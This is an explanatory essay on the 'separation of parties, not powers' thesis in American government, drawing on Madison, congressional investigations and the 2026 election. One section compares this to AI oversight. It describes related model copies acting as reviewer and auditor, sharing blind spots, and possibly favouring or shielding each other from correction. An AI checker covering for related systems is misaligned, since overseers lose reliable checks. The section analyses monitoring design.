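# Separation of parties rather than powers in American government, and whether related AI systems would act like members of one party

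## Madison's checks and balances, and what parties changed

The separation of powers is the division of the United States federal government into three branches. Congress, which consists of the House of Representatives and the Senate, makes the laws. The president heads the executive branch and carries out the laws, and the federal courts decide cases under them. James Madison, who did as much as anyone to shape the Constitution of 1787, expected the branches to restrain one another because the people in each would guard its powers against the rest. This mutual restraint is usually called "checks and balances."

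The Constitution does not mention political parties, but a president and a majority of Congress may belong to the same one, and then the supposed rivals share a platform, donors and a stake in the next election. In 2006 the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, that competition between parties does most of the restraining that Madison expected from competition between branches. If they are right, the strength of the checks on a president depends mainly on which party controls Congress. A similar problem could arise in artificial intelligence, because companies now use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems, and both may come out of the same training.

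### The mechanism in *Federalist 51*

Madison explained checks and balances in *Federalist 51* (1788), one of 85 essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote to persuade New York to ratify the Constitution. A constitution can list the powers of each branch, but the list alone does not stop one branch from taking the powers of the others, so the government also needs a way to prevent this.

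Part of Madison's answer was that the members of each branch should depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointment or pay. If Congress could cut a judge's salary after an unwelcome ruling, the judge's independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". The Constitution therefore forbids Congress to cut the pay of sitting judges, or to raise or cut a president's pay during a term. Madison admitted that judges are an exception on appointments, since the president picks them and the Senate approves them, but he argued that life tenure would soon destroy any sense of dependence.

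The "great security", though, was to give the officials of each branch "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others.

Each branch has ways to check the others. The president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress controls the budget, because the executive may spend only what a law allows. The Senate confirms or rejects the president's choices for judgeships and senior posts. The House can impeach an official, or bring formal charges, by a simple majority; the Senate then holds a trial and can remove the official by a two-thirds vote. Courts can refuse to apply a law or an order that conflicts with the Constitution. The Constitution does not explicitly mention this power, called judicial review, which the Supreme Court asserted in 1803. The branches are not required to use most of these powers.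 The House would break no rule if it never impeached anyone, nor would the Senate if it confirmed every nominee.

The design therefore also depends on officials' motives. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," and that an official's personal interest must be tied to the constitutional rights of the office. Suppose a president starts spending money that Congress has refused to grant. By this reasoning, a representative who wants power should object, because members of Congress have less power if Congress loses control of spending. Madison also wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary," and the mechanism was attractive because it does not require anyone to be public-spirited.

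Madison also saw a safeguard outside the branches. He argues in the essay that so large a country would contain so many interests and religious sects that a majority could seldom hold together for an unjust purpose. A national party that holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress for years is at least the kind of lasting majority he considered unlikely.

### A constitution written without parties

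Madison's generation had thought about parties and disliked them. The historian Richard Hofstadter, in *A constitution against parties*, traces their low standing in American political theory to what Americans believed they had seen in Georgian England, their own provincial capitals and past republics, where parties seemed divisive and selfish. Hofstadter also warns against assuming that eighteenth-century parties were like modern ones. No one in 1788 had seen a national organisation that put up candidates for every office and asked voters to support the whole ticket.

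The original rules for choosing a president show how little the drafters had planned for parties. Each elector cast two votes, and the winner became president and the runner-up vice president. In 1796 this gave John Adams a vice president from the opposing party, Thomas Jefferson. In 1800 it produced a tie between Jefferson and his own running mate, and in 1804 the Twelfth Amendment changed the rule. By then Madison was secretary of state and a leader of the party he and Jefferson had built in the 1790s.

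The country amended the electoral rules. It left the theory of checks and balances as it was.

### The motive that Madison did not supply

Levinson and Pildes accept that each branch has the means to resist the others, but they object that Madison never showed why an official's ambition would attach to the branch. The ambitions in Congress belong to its 535 voting members, who want to win re-election, pass the laws they favour and perhaps move up to higher office. Defending the powers of Congress sometimes helps with those aims and sometimes hinders them. Once parties exist, it often hinders them, because a legislator's career and policy goals usually depend more on the party's success than on the institution's.

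In an interview for *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, NYU Law's account of the article and its reception, Pildes said the aim was to get people to question "taken-for-granted mythologies". *Separation of Powers Metatheory*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, notes that the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule also rejected the assumption about ambition in 2010. The essay also describes a quite different school, which uses historical materials to define the proper domain of each branch. That work can settle who holds a power, but Levinson and Pildes asked whether the holder will want to use it.

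Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, praised the article but thought it might overstate its case in places. According to NYU Law, his example was Arlen Specter, the Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee under the Republican president George W. Bush and who tried to protect the powers of Congress. Specter's efforts are fair evidence that institutional loyalty (a willingness to defend the powers of one's own body, whatever the party interest) does exist. But Sunstein added that Specter had not had notable success, which is roughly what we would expect if the article's thesis is right. A loyal committee chair can complain and hold hearings, but passing a law or blocking a budget takes a majority, and the rest of the majority also belonged to the president's party.

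### Two systems under one constitution

Levinson and Pildes conclude that the United States has at least two systems of separated powers. Under unified government, one party holds the presidency, the House and the Senate. Under divided government, the president's party lacks a majority in at least one chamber. The legal powers are the same in both. When government is divided, the division between the parties follows the division between the branches, and party rivalry produces something much like the contest Madison described. When government is unified, party rivalry no longer sets the branches against each other, and the contest between Congress and the president largely fades.

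They say "at least" two because parties vary in cohesion, which is how far members of one party agree and vote together, and in polarization, which is how far apart the two parties stand. For much of the mid-twentieth century, the Democrats in Congress included a large bloc of Southern conservatives who often voted with Republicans, so a Democratic president with Democratic majorities could still face real opposition. Whether government is unified should matter more as the parties become more cohesive and polarized.

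Madison, like Levinson and Pildes, would expect a Democratic House to demand documents from a Republican president, so evidence from divided government alone can't distinguish their theories. Their predictions differ under unified government. If attachment to their branch were enough to motivate members of Congress, they would investigate and obstruct a president of their own party about as often as one from the other party. If party supplies most of the motive, they should do so much less often.

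Divided government is not better in every respect. An opposition majority may investigate trivial matters or block a sensible law because doing so embarrasses the president. The claim is that the motive to oppose the president comes from party rivalry, and legislators with that motive may still judge poorly what deserves opposition.

Levinson and Pildes extend the argument to judges. They conclude, in a sentence quoted by NYU Law, that strongly independent judicial review "may be possible only when least necessary", because courts tend to uphold a president's actions when Congress supports them or even just stays silent. One of their remedies is to give the minority party its own powers, such as the power to demand evidence.

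### How often one party holds everything

The thesis matters because unified government has been common. Levinson and Pildes report that government was unified about 60% of the time from 1832 to 1992. Between 1900 and 1952, 22 of 26 national elections produced unified government, and the exceptions were the midterms of 1910, 1918, 1930 and 1946. But from 1969 to 2000, government was divided for 26 of 32 years, and was unified only during Jimmy Carter's four years and Bill Clinton's first two.

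Since then the two conditions have alternated.

| Period | President | House | Senate | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2001 | Bush (R) | R | R, on the vice president's vote | Unified |
| June 2001–2003 | Bush (R) | R | D | Divided |
| 2003–2007 | Bush (R) | R | R | Unified |
| 2007–2009 | Bush (R) | D | D | Divided |
| 2009–2011 | Obama (D) | D | D | Unified |
| 2011–2015 | Obama (D) | R | D | Divided |
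| 2015–2017 | Obama (D) | R | R | Divided |
| 2017–2019 | Trump (R) | R | R | Unified |
| 2019–2021 | Trump (R) | D | R | Divided |
| 2021–2023 | Biden (D) | D | D, on the vice president's vote | Unified |
| 2023–2025 | Biden (D) | R | D | Divided |
| 2025–2027 | Trump (R) | R | R | Unified |
| From January 2027 | Trump (R) | D | D | Divided |

Government will have been unified for 12 of the 26 years from January 2001 to January 2027, not counting a few months in 2001 that ended when one Republican senator quit the party. The unified periods have also become short. Clinton, Obama, Trump, Biden and then Trump again each took office with their party controlling both chambers and lost at least one at the next midterm. Bush is the exception, because he regained the Senate in 2002. These changes make it possible to test the thesis by comparing how Congress behaves toward the same president before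 and after control changes.

### The 2026 election

The latest such change is about to happen. Republicans have held the presidency and both chambers since January 2025. The Associated Press, in a report that MPR News published as *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026), described the outgoing Congress as a "rubber stamp" for much of President Trump's agenda. That is a journalist's summary and no measurement, but it is the behaviour that the thesis predicts. (The "unified control" in the headline refers to Congress alone. With a Republican president, the government as a whole will be divided.)

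Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026. They will have a Senate caucus of 56 against 44 Republicans, as Altimari and Lesniewski (2026) reported in *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* when the Alaska race was settled. According to Inquisitr's *Mary Peltola beats Dan Sullivan as Democrats clinch 56-44 Senate majority* (2026), the party gained nine seats, and its caucus includes two independents, Angus King and Bernie Sanders.

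On 4 December, Democrats had 260 House seats, 87 more than the Republicans (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). The last larger majority was in 1990, when Democrats won 267 seats. Two Louisiana seats are still undecided and go to runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*), so the final Democratic total will be 260, 261 or 262.

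Democrats will have enough seats to use some of Madison's checks, but not all of them. A simple majority can hold hearings, reject a nominee, refuse money or impeach, and party leaders have already signalled that they will investigate. Trump has promised vetoes, and overriding one takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Democrats will therefore be able to block a good deal but will enact little without Republican help.

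A narrow House majority also lets small groups within a party "wield a lot of influence", as the political scientist Michele Swers told Lee. But with 260 seats, Democratic leaders could lose about 40 of their own members on a vote and still win it.

From January, the same president will face the same constitutional powers, but a different party will hold them. The test will be imperfect because a heavy defeat also gives the president's remaining co-partisans (officials of the same party, whichever branch they sit in) reason to think that loyalty may hurt them politically, and some may grow more critical for that reason alone.

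### The same question about AI systems

Suppose an online shop uses an AI model to write the software that approves refunds. A second copy of the model reviews each change before it goes live and can reject it. A third copy audits a sample of the reviews and alerts a human manager if the reviewer has approved a change it should have rejected. The shop has separated the jobs much as the Constitution separates powers, and the reviewer's power to reject changes and the auditor's power to alert the manager are means in Madison's sense.

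But all three are copies of the same model. A model of this kind is a large network of numbers set by training, and the copies have identical numbers. They differ only in their instructions and the material they are given. Suppose the first copy leaves a flaw that lets a customer claim one refund twice. If training left the model poor at recognising that sort of flaw, the reviewer may well miss it too, and the auditor may find nothing wrong with the review. If the reviewer and the auditor each missed one flaw in ten, independently, and the auditor checked every change, one flaw in a hundred would get past both. If they missed the same flaws, one in ten would get past both, the same as with the reviewer alone.

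A model's developer is the company that trains it, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, not the programmer who later uses it. Training begins with a long, expensive stage in which the network learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. This produces a base model. The developer then trains the base model to follow instructions, using further data, methods and grading that together form the training recipe. Two models are related if they share a developer, a base model or a training recipe, or if one learned from the other's output. Exact copies are the extreme case of related models. A checker is an AI system that reviews, grades or audits another's work.

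The comparison with parties is imperfect because copies of an AI model may fail to check each other for a different reason. A senator who goes easy on a president of the same party usually understands what the president did but lacks a reason to object. A model checking another copy's work may have clear instructions to object but fail to detect the problem. In Madison's terms, this shared blind spot is a defect of means. A tendency to favour work that resembles the checker's own, or to shield another copy from correction, would be closer to a defect of motive. Better tools might fix the blind spot without reducing the favouritism.

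Choosing an auditor from a different developer would be the closest equivalent to divided government. The benefit would depend on how much the two developers' models differ, and they may still be similar because developers train on much of the same public text.

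## Why politicians' ambition follows the party more than the branch

Madison relied on officials' motives because he thought a determined majority would ignore written limits on government, which he called "parchment barriers". Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, argues that this approach works only if officials' motives lead them to uphold those limits and the arrangement that gives them power is hard for its opponents to undo. Madison never explained how the Constitution would meet either condition.

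Magill points out in *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* that the government consists of individuals and smaller bodies whose incentives "do not neatly track the institution within which they are located", so a branch does not act with a single interest. Magill found this reassuring because officials with such different voters, jobs and habits were unlikely to collude to put power in a few hands. Power would therefore stay dispersed whatever the courts said about the three branches. But this assumes that nothing aligns the officials' incentives, and a cohesive party can. For example, a representative from rural Idaho and a senator from Florida answer to different voters, but both may need the same president to succeed.

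### What a member gains from a stronger Congress

Levinson had examined the incentives more closely in an earlier article, *Empire-Building Government in Constitutional Law* (2005). Lawyers often assume that government bodies try to increase their own power, much as firms try to increase their profits. Levinson objected that officials make the decisions, and that an official may gain very little from a more powerful institution.

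The president is the exception. Nzelibe's *Partisan Conflicts over Presidential Authority* quotes Levinson's observation in the article that presidents can "consume a much greater share of the power of their institution" than members of Congress can, and so should invest more in enlarging it. For example, a president who wins a dispute with Congress over who may set tariffs can then set them, while a representative who helps Congress win gets one of 435 House votes on what they should be. The Senate and the president would still have a say.

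Members also worry, more urgently, about keeping their seats. The political scientist David Mayhew built a theory of Congress on this in 1974. According to adambrown.info's reading notes, *Mayhew*, he reasoned that members may have several goals but must win re-election to achieve any of them, and that they believe they are always in danger of losing. Mayhew thought scholars should study individual members of Congress rather than groups such as parties, which was sensible in 1974, when parties in Congress were loose. The same individual ambition now gives members strong reasons to stay with their party.

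### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the choice can be. Suppose a member of Congress values their seat at 100, and the House is about to vote on whether to investigate the president. A successful investigation would strengthen Congress, which is worth 50 to Congress as a whole. If all 535 members share that gain equally, each gets 50 ÷ 535, or about 0.09.

Voting for the investigation also affects the member's chance of re-election. If the president belongs to the member's party, the vote annoys the party's supporters and lowers that chance by 2 percentage points, a loss of 2 (2% of 100). If the president belongs to the other party, the vote pleases those supporters and raises the chance by 1 point, a gain of 1.

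| | President is a co-partisan | President is from the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Member's share of the gain to Congress | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Effect on re-election | −2.00 | +1.00 |
| Total | −1.91 | +1.09 |

The member votes against the first investigation and for the second, although both are worth the same to Congress. The member would vote for the first only if their share of the gain to Congress exceeded 2, which would require a total gain of more than 2 × 535, or 1,070. That is more than ten times the value of the member's own seat.

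Even the 0.09 overstates a member's incentive to vote for the investigation, because if it goes ahead, every member receives a share of the benefit, including those who voted against it. Unless the vote is close, a member can therefore oppose the investigation, avoid the electoral penalty and still gain from a slightly stronger Congress. The penalty, by contrast, depends on the member's own vote, whether or not that vote decides the outcome.

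The weakest assumption is that members share the gain equally. A committee chair who runs the investigation gets publicity and influence that other members do not. If the chair's share were a tenth of the gain, it would be worth 5, and the chair would still be 3 ahead after the electoral penalty. This may partly explain why institutional loyalty, when it does appear, is often found in people like Arlen Specter, who had a committee to run. But the chair still needs votes from members whose share is 0.09.

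The electoral effects will also vary. In a district where most voters dislike the president, a member of the president's party may gain votes by supporting an investigation. The example shows only that each member's share of the gain to Congress is so small that almost any electoral effect will outweigh it, so the causes and direction of those effects matter a great deal.

### What ties a member to the president's party

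The simplest tie between politicians of the same party is that they agree on policy. A Republican who entered politics to cut taxes and put conservative judges on the courts needs a Republican president to sign the tax bill and pick the judges. An investigation that weakens the president puts both at risk. A member of Congress may hold back out of sincere conviction, rather than cowardice or careerism, because these policies matter more to him or her than whether Congress wins a dispute with the president over documents.

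Nzelibe gives several cases in which members of Congress opposed their own party's president or supported the other party's. Republican senators gave the Republican president Dwight Eisenhower more trouble than anyone else over the power to negotiate treaties. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, got a warmer response from Republicans than from his own party when he sought authority over trade. Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, tried to persuade Republicans to give Clinton more power over war. Nzelibe argues that each party wants a strong president on the issues where it has an advantage and a weak one on the issues that favour its opponents. These cases count against a crude version of the party theory, in which members simply back their own president. They give little support to Madison's version, because the members were still pursuing their party's aims rather than power for Congress.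 Nzelibe claims only that such behaviour is frequent enough to be interesting, not that it is the rule.

Elections also tie politicians to their party. American voters once often chose one party for president and the other for Congress. In 1984, when Ronald Reagan won 49 states, 190 of the 435 House districts voted for a president of one party and a representative of the other. In 2024 only 16 did. In 2016, for the first time, every state with a Senate race chose a senator from the party it supported for president. A member of the president's party who can't expect many votes from the president's opponents has little to gain by pleasing them, and loses votes when discouraged supporters of the president stay home.

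Loyalty to the president does not always help a politician's career. If a president becomes unpopular enough, the party members who stay closest may lose their seats, and some will try to distance themselves from the White House. But doing this alone is awkward, because voters who dislike the president can vote for the other party, while those who like the president may resent the criticism.

Party organisations add rewards and penalties of their own. Fong (2024), drawing on earlier work by Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, explains why members accept these. Everyone in a congressional party wants it to win a majority, and a good party reputation helps. But building that reputation requires individual members to cast some votes that they or their constituents dislike, and each would prefer that someone else cast them. Members therefore give their leaders control over procedure and political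 resources, which leaders can use to keep the party united.

A party begins with much the same problem as Congress, since all members share the benefit of defending the group but the burden falls on individuals. Parties have gone much further toward solving this problem because their leaders influence committee posts, help raise campaign money and decide which bills get a vote. Nobody has comparable rewards to offer members who defend Congress as an institution. The Speaker formally leads the whole House but owes the job to the majority party.

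In 1981 Phil Gramm, a Democratic representative from Texas, helped write the budget through which Reagan, a Republican, cut domestic spending. House Democrats punished him in January 1983 by removing him from the Budget Committee. Gramm resigned from the House, ran for the same seat as a Republican and won it back within weeks. The punishment failed to control Gramm, but it left the Democrats more united, because a member who often voted with the Republicans had now joined them.

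Primaries are the fourth tie and perhaps now the strongest. A primary is the election in which voters choose a party's candidate, and in many states only voters registered with the party may take part. Where one party wins every general election, the primary is the only contest an incumbent is likely to lose. Turnout is usually low, and those who vote tend to care about politics and to like their party's president. The Constitution gives presidents no power to dismiss members of Congress, but a president can threaten a member by endorsing a primary challenger. If the president is popular, the party's voters may follow the endorsement and replace the incumbent.

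### How parties first created the rivalry

In the early republic, it was presidential candidates who depended on members of Congress. From 1800, members of Congress met by party to nominate presidential candidates, a system critics called "King Caucus". The Federalist Party soon faded, and the caucus of Jefferson and Madison's party then came close to choosing the president. Madison had warned against letting one branch appoint the members of another, but a congressional caucus nominated him for president in 1808.

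Congress had a second way to influence who became president, because the House would choose if no candidate won a majority of the electors. Lowi (1997), in *President v. Congress*, argues that Congress had become the president's real constituency, much as a parliament is for a prime minister. On this account, the United States was moving toward a fusion of powers, with one party in Congress directing the whole government.

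The caucus system broke down in 1824. Its candidate, William Crawford, came third. Andrew Jackson won the most votes but not a majority, and the House chose John Quincy Adams instead. Jackson's supporters then organised voters across the country and won him the presidency in 1828. Presidents gained a following outside Congress as national conventions of party delegates replaced the caucus and parties began to choose electors who had pledged to support the party's candidate.

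Jackson used the presidency's independence to veto 12 bills, more than the six previous presidents combined. Lowi concludes that the separation of powers "was saved by the very institution" that nearly every founder despised, the political party. The organisers of the new parties wanted to win elections, and an independent presidency was an unplanned by-product.

The events that followed fit Levinson and Pildes's argument rather well. In 1834 the Senate, controlled by Jackson's opponents, censured him for his conduct in a struggle over the national bank. The censure was a formal condemnation without legal effect. Jackson's party later won a majority in the Senate, and in January 1837, just before he left office, that majority voted to strike the censure from the Senate's record. The Senate had the same powers in both years, and Jackson was still president. Parties had made it possible for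 a president to resist Congress, and Congress's willingness to oppose him then depended on which party controlled it.

### Why the effect was weaker in the mid-twentieth century

A party can align its members' incentives only to the extent that they want similar things, and for several decades the Democrats did not. Franklin Roosevelt had huge Democratic majorities in 1938, but conservative Democrats were obstructing his programme, so he campaigned against several of them in that year's primaries. Senators Walter George of Georgia, Ellison Smith of South Carolina and Millard Tydings of Maryland all won. His one notable success was against John O'Connor, a New York representative who chaired the House Rules Committee. Southern Democrats had their own local support, and voters did not necessarily regard opposition to the president as disloyalty to the party.

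The Senate vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1964 shows how little a party label could predict. President Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, wanted the bill, and his party controlled both chambers of Congress, with a very large majority in the Senate. Yet a larger share of Republican senators voted for it (27 of 33, or 82%) than of Democratic senators (46 of 67, or 69%).

The conflict over civil rights also broke up that party system. Lowi describes how it split the white South from the Democratic Party. As conservative Southerners moved to the Republicans over the following decades, the Democrats lost their most conservative wing and the Republicans became more conservative. Each party grew more cohesive, and by the time Pildes surveyed the result in *Why the Center Does Not Hold* (2011), the parties were further apart than at any time since the late nineteenth century.

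Congressional Quarterly's vote counts provide a rough measure of party cohesion. A majority of House Democrats opposed a majority of House Republicans on 27% of recorded votes in 1970 and 76% in 2017. On those votes, the average member sided with the party roughly 60% of the time in 1970 and more than 90% in 2017. The figures probably exaggerate how far members agree, because majority leaders produce some of the cohesion by deciding what comes to a vote and tending to avoid bills that would split their party.

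A more recent example is the tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025, the centrepiece of his legislative programme. Only two House Republicans and three Republican senators voted against the final bill, and no Democrat in either chamber voted for it.

These changes alter the numbers in the invented example. In a loose party, voting to investigate a co-partisan president might reduce a member's chance of re-election by only a twentieth of a point, a loss of 0.05. The member's share of the gain to Congress, though only 0.09, would then outweigh that loss. In a cohesive party, polarization adds to the penalty because the members most likely to benefit from a weakened president are opponents whose policies the party strongly opposes. Madison's mechanism may therefore have looked more convincing in the 1950s and 1960s than it does now, even to careful observers, because parties were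 then too divided to overpower it.

In 1997, Lowi drew a different lesson from three decades of mostly divided government. He thought each party now controlled its own branch and would keep it, giving the country an "Absolute Separation of Powers". That forecast failed within four years, when Republicans took the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

### What happened to members who broke with their party

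In January 2021, ten House Republicans voted to impeach Trump after the attack on the Capitol. Four of them did not run again in 2022 (Anthony Gonzalez, John Katko, Adam Kinzinger and Fred Upton), and four lost their primaries (Liz Cheney, Jaime Herrera Beutler, Peter Meijer and Tom Rice). Only David Valadao and Dan Newhouse were reelected.

Of the six House Republicans who voted to impeach Trump in 2021 and then sought another term, four lost their primaries. In most election years, fewer than ten of the roughly 400 House incumbents who run again do. The retirements are harder to interpret, because new district maps had also hurt Kinzinger's and Upton's chances of reelection. Cheney's defeat is the clearest case. She had been the third-ranking Republican in the House and had a conservative voting record, but House Republicans removed her from the leadership in May 2021, and a challenger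 endorsed by Trump beat her in the Wyoming primary by more than 35 points.

The form of the primary seems to matter. Valadao and Newhouse ran in California and Washington, where candidates of all parties compete in one primary and the top two advance, so both could draw on voters outside the party. Herrera Beutler still lost under the same system in Washington. Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, who had voted to convict Trump in the Senate trial, also faced an opponent with Trump's endorsement in 2022. Alaska had just adopted a single primary from which four candidates advanced, followed by a general election in which voters ranked them. Murkowski won, but she might well have lost a primary limited to Republicans, as she had in 2010 before winning the general election as a write-in candidate.

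Many members of Congress will never risk a primary challenge by opposing their party's president. In June 2025, Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed Trump's tax and spending bill, and Trump said he would look for a primary challenger. Tillis announced the next day that he would not seek another term. Other members can see this and change their votes before they are threatened, so counting the dissenters who lost primaries will understate the effect of primaries. It is hard to say by how much, because voting records don't distinguish members who vote with the president out of fear from those who agree with him.

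Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, defeated Senator John Cornyn in May 2026 in a runoff, the second round of the Republican primary. Birenbaum, Guo and Martinez (2026), in *Ken Paxton defeats John Cornyn in Texas U.S. Senate GOP runoff*, called it "a crushing blow to the Texas GOP's old guard", which had been losing ground to Paxton's wing of the party for some years. Cornyn had angered Texas Republicans in 2022 by negotiating a gun law with Democrats, and in 2023 he had suggested that Trump's time had passed. But in 2025 he supported Trump on nearly every vote and advertised that he had. His defeat is therefore poor evidence that primary voters punish current opposition to a president. If anything, it suggests that a long run of loyal votes may not make up for a reputation for compromise.

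Paxton then lost the general election to the Democrat James Talarico, ending a Republican winning streak of more than three decades in Texas statewide elections (Jackson, 2026, *Democrat James Talarico to flip Texas Senate seat in historic upset*). *Ken Paxton's Teflon-esque run ends in loss to James Talarico* (Klibanoff, 2026) described Paxton's campaign as a "grudge match" that helped the Democrats win. Cornyn might have lost too, since Democrats gained nine Senate seats that day. Still, the case shows that primary voters and party leaders can want different things. Leaders care a great deal about holding the majority, while a primary voter may prefer losing with a fighter to winning with someone he or she distrusts.

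Democrats have punished dissent as well. In January 2022 President Biden wanted the Senate to change its rules so that a voting-rights bill could pass without the usual 60 votes. Senator Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, then a Democrat, refused to support the change, and within days the executive board of the Arizona Democratic Party censured her. She left the party that December and did not run again in 2024, when Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, won the seat. Sinema said she was protecting a Senate rule that encourages compromise. The rule also made her own vote valuable, so her motives may have been mixed. But Madison expected mixed motives, and Sinema was defending the Senate's procedures against a president of her own party.

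Joe Manchin of West Virginia cast the same vote and remained chair of the Senate Energy Committee. Trump had won his state by 39 points in 2020, and Democrats had no realistic chance of replacing Manchin with a more loyal senator. When Manchin retired in 2024, a Republican won the seat.

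## Investigations and impeachment under one-party and divided control

Investigations test the party thesis more directly than laws or budgets, because little can stop a committee's majority from holding one. A congressional committee can call witnesses and issue subpoenas, which are legally binding orders to testify or hand over documents. The president can't veto a hearing, and the majority doesn't need the minority's votes. If a committee doesn't investigate a scandal, the most likely reason is that its majority didn't want to.

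Members who lead an inquiry also gain publicity from it, as Kriner and Schickler (2014) note in *Investigating the President*. So if institutional loyalty can lead members to check a president under unified government, we should expect them to do so in hearings.

### A century of hearings

Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler tried to find every congressional investigation of the executive branch from 1898 to 2014. In an article for Good Authority, they report nearly 12,000 days of hearings. Congress was consistently more willing to investigate when the other party held the White House, and the difference was larger when the parties were further apart.

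They divide the period into three parts. From 1898 to 1936, and again from 1981, the parties were polarized, and under unified government the president's allies routinely ignored calls for serious investigations. Between 1937 and 1980, Congress regularly investigated alleged misconduct even when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Martin Dies and Howard Smith, both Democrats, ran hostile inquiries into agencies that Franklin Roosevelt's administration had created. J. William Fulbright, the Democratic chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, ran a hostile inquiry into Lyndon Johnson's handling of Vietnam.

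That middle period is the best evidence that Madison's contest between the branches can survive unified government. But these chairs strongly disagreed with the president's policies, and their party was too loosely organized to stop them. If they had been defending Congress for its own sake, committees should have kept investigating presidents of their own party after the parties polarized, and on Kriner and Schickler's account they mostly did not.

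### What a hearing costs the president

Members of Congress from the president's party have a good reason to avoid hearings, because hearings make presidents less popular. Kriner and Schickler found 3,507 hearings between 1953 and 2006 that contained a specific allegation of misconduct by the executive branch, and compared the number of hearing days in each month with the president's approval rating. Unpopular presidents also attract more investigations, so Kriner and Schickler isolated the effect of hearings by using the number of days Congress sat each month, which affects how many hearings it can hold but should not otherwise change what voters think of the president.

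Going from no hearing days in a month to 20 lowered approval by about 2.5 percentage points. Twenty days is well above the monthly average of just over nine and the median of five, according to a summary published by LSE (2014). Most of the loss carries over to the next month, so in the model a second month at the same pace would bring the total close to 5 points. Each day of hearings lowered approval by about as much under unified government as under divided government.

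A scandal might have hurt the president even if no committee had investigated it, so Kriner and Schickler also ran an experiment. In April 2011 they showed 1,167 American adults a mock news story about new greenhouse gas rules. Among those who read only that the rules were coming, 48% approved of President Obama. Approval was 8 points lower among people who read that a Democratic Senate committee was investigating whether Obama had abused his powers, and 5.5 points lower among those who read the same about a Republican House committee. When the story attributed the charge to "some political observers" instead, approval barely changed.

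The sample was young and leaned Democratic, and the gap between 8 and 5.5 is on the edge of statistical significance. Still, it makes sense that criticism from a president's own side is more believable. Investigations by members of the president's own party may therefore do the most damage, but those members may also have the least reason to start them.

### The House and the Senate

The party effect is clearer in the House. David Parker and Matthew Dull's "Divided We Quarrel" (2009) measured how often congressional investigations happened from 1947 to 2004, how many days they lasted and how many pages of record they produced. According to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond*, the study found that divided government and polarization were associated with more frequent and longer investigations in the House, but not in the Senate. Popular presidents faced fewer investigations.

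One possible reason senators behave differently is that they have been less exposed to voters. State legislatures chose senators until the Seventeenth Amendment introduced direct election in 1913. Lowande and Peck (2015), in *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection*, used that change to test this explanation. They found 353 investigations of alleged wrongdoing in the executive branch between 1789 and 1927, and recorded for each department and year whether either chamber had opened one.

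Before the Seventeenth Amendment introduced direct election of senators, a Senate majority was only 1 percentage point more likely to investigate a given department when the president belonged to the other party. Afterwards, it was 23 points more likely. The House, whose members had always faced voters, investigated more under divided government in both periods. These results fit the idea that elections provide the motive.

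However, the "after" period includes very little divided government. Between 1913 and 1927, the president's opponents controlled Congress only from 1919 to 1921, when Woodrow Wilson faced a Republican Congress just after World War I. A burst of inquiries into wartime spending could account for much of the 23 points. The result also fits poorly with Parker and Dull's finding of no effect in the Senate after decades of direct elections.

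The Senate's record under Donald Trump fits Parker and Dull better. Early in Trump's first term, Kriner and Schickler complained that both chambers' investigations of Russian interference in the 2016 election were feeble, and that Devin Nunes, the Republican leading the House inquiry, had met secretly with the White House he was supposed to be investigating. But the Republican-led Senate Intelligence Committee continued its investigation, and by August 2020 it had published five volumes of findings with bipartisan support.

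### One war under two majorities

Comparisons across a century mix different presidents, scandals and parties. The Iraq War allows a tighter comparison, because control of Congress changed while George W. Bush remained president. In *Can Enhanced Oversight Repair “The Broken Branch”?*, Kriner (2009) examined 389 hearing records that mentioned Iraq between March 2003 and April 2008, and identified the hearings that included some criticism of how the administration was running the war.

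Under Republican majorities, Congress held just over one day of critical hearings a month. After Democrats took over in January 2007, the rate was about four times as high, and Congress held more critical hearings in 15 months than it had in almost four years before that. The Republican-era figure overstates how much scrutiny the majority initiated, because nearly a tenth of those hearings were informal sessions that the Democratic minority organised.

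Because the war was changing, Kriner also controlled for American casualties, major events in Iraq and the number of days Congress sat. Divided government was still associated with roughly twice as many critical hearings.

He adds that few of the subjects Democrats took up in early 2007 were new. Shortages of body armour and abuses by private contractors were known well before the election. His strongest example is the neglect of wounded soldiers at Walter Reed, the army hospital in Washington. It had rarely come up in Republican hearings, although one included praise for the army's "seamless transition" of soldiers to civilian life. But *The Washington Post* exposed the worst conditions at the hospital in February 2007, which gave Democrats a prompt that Republicans had not had. The contractors and the body armour are therefore better evidence that the majority's motives had changed.

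Henry Waxman, a Democratic representative, pointed out that Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee took five hours of testimony about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, while the House had heard 140 hours on whether Bill Clinton misused the White House Christmas card list. Kriner's essay and the approval study both repeat this comparison. Waxman chose the two cases to embarrass Republicans, but they also show that a party can neglect a serious matter under its own president and pursue a trivial one under an opponent.

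### Why some studies find no difference

In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew found no party effect on investigations, similar to his better-known argument about major laws. He counted "publicity probes", investigations of the executive that reached the front page of *The New York Times* on at least 20 days. According to Kriner, these were spread about evenly between unified and divided government.

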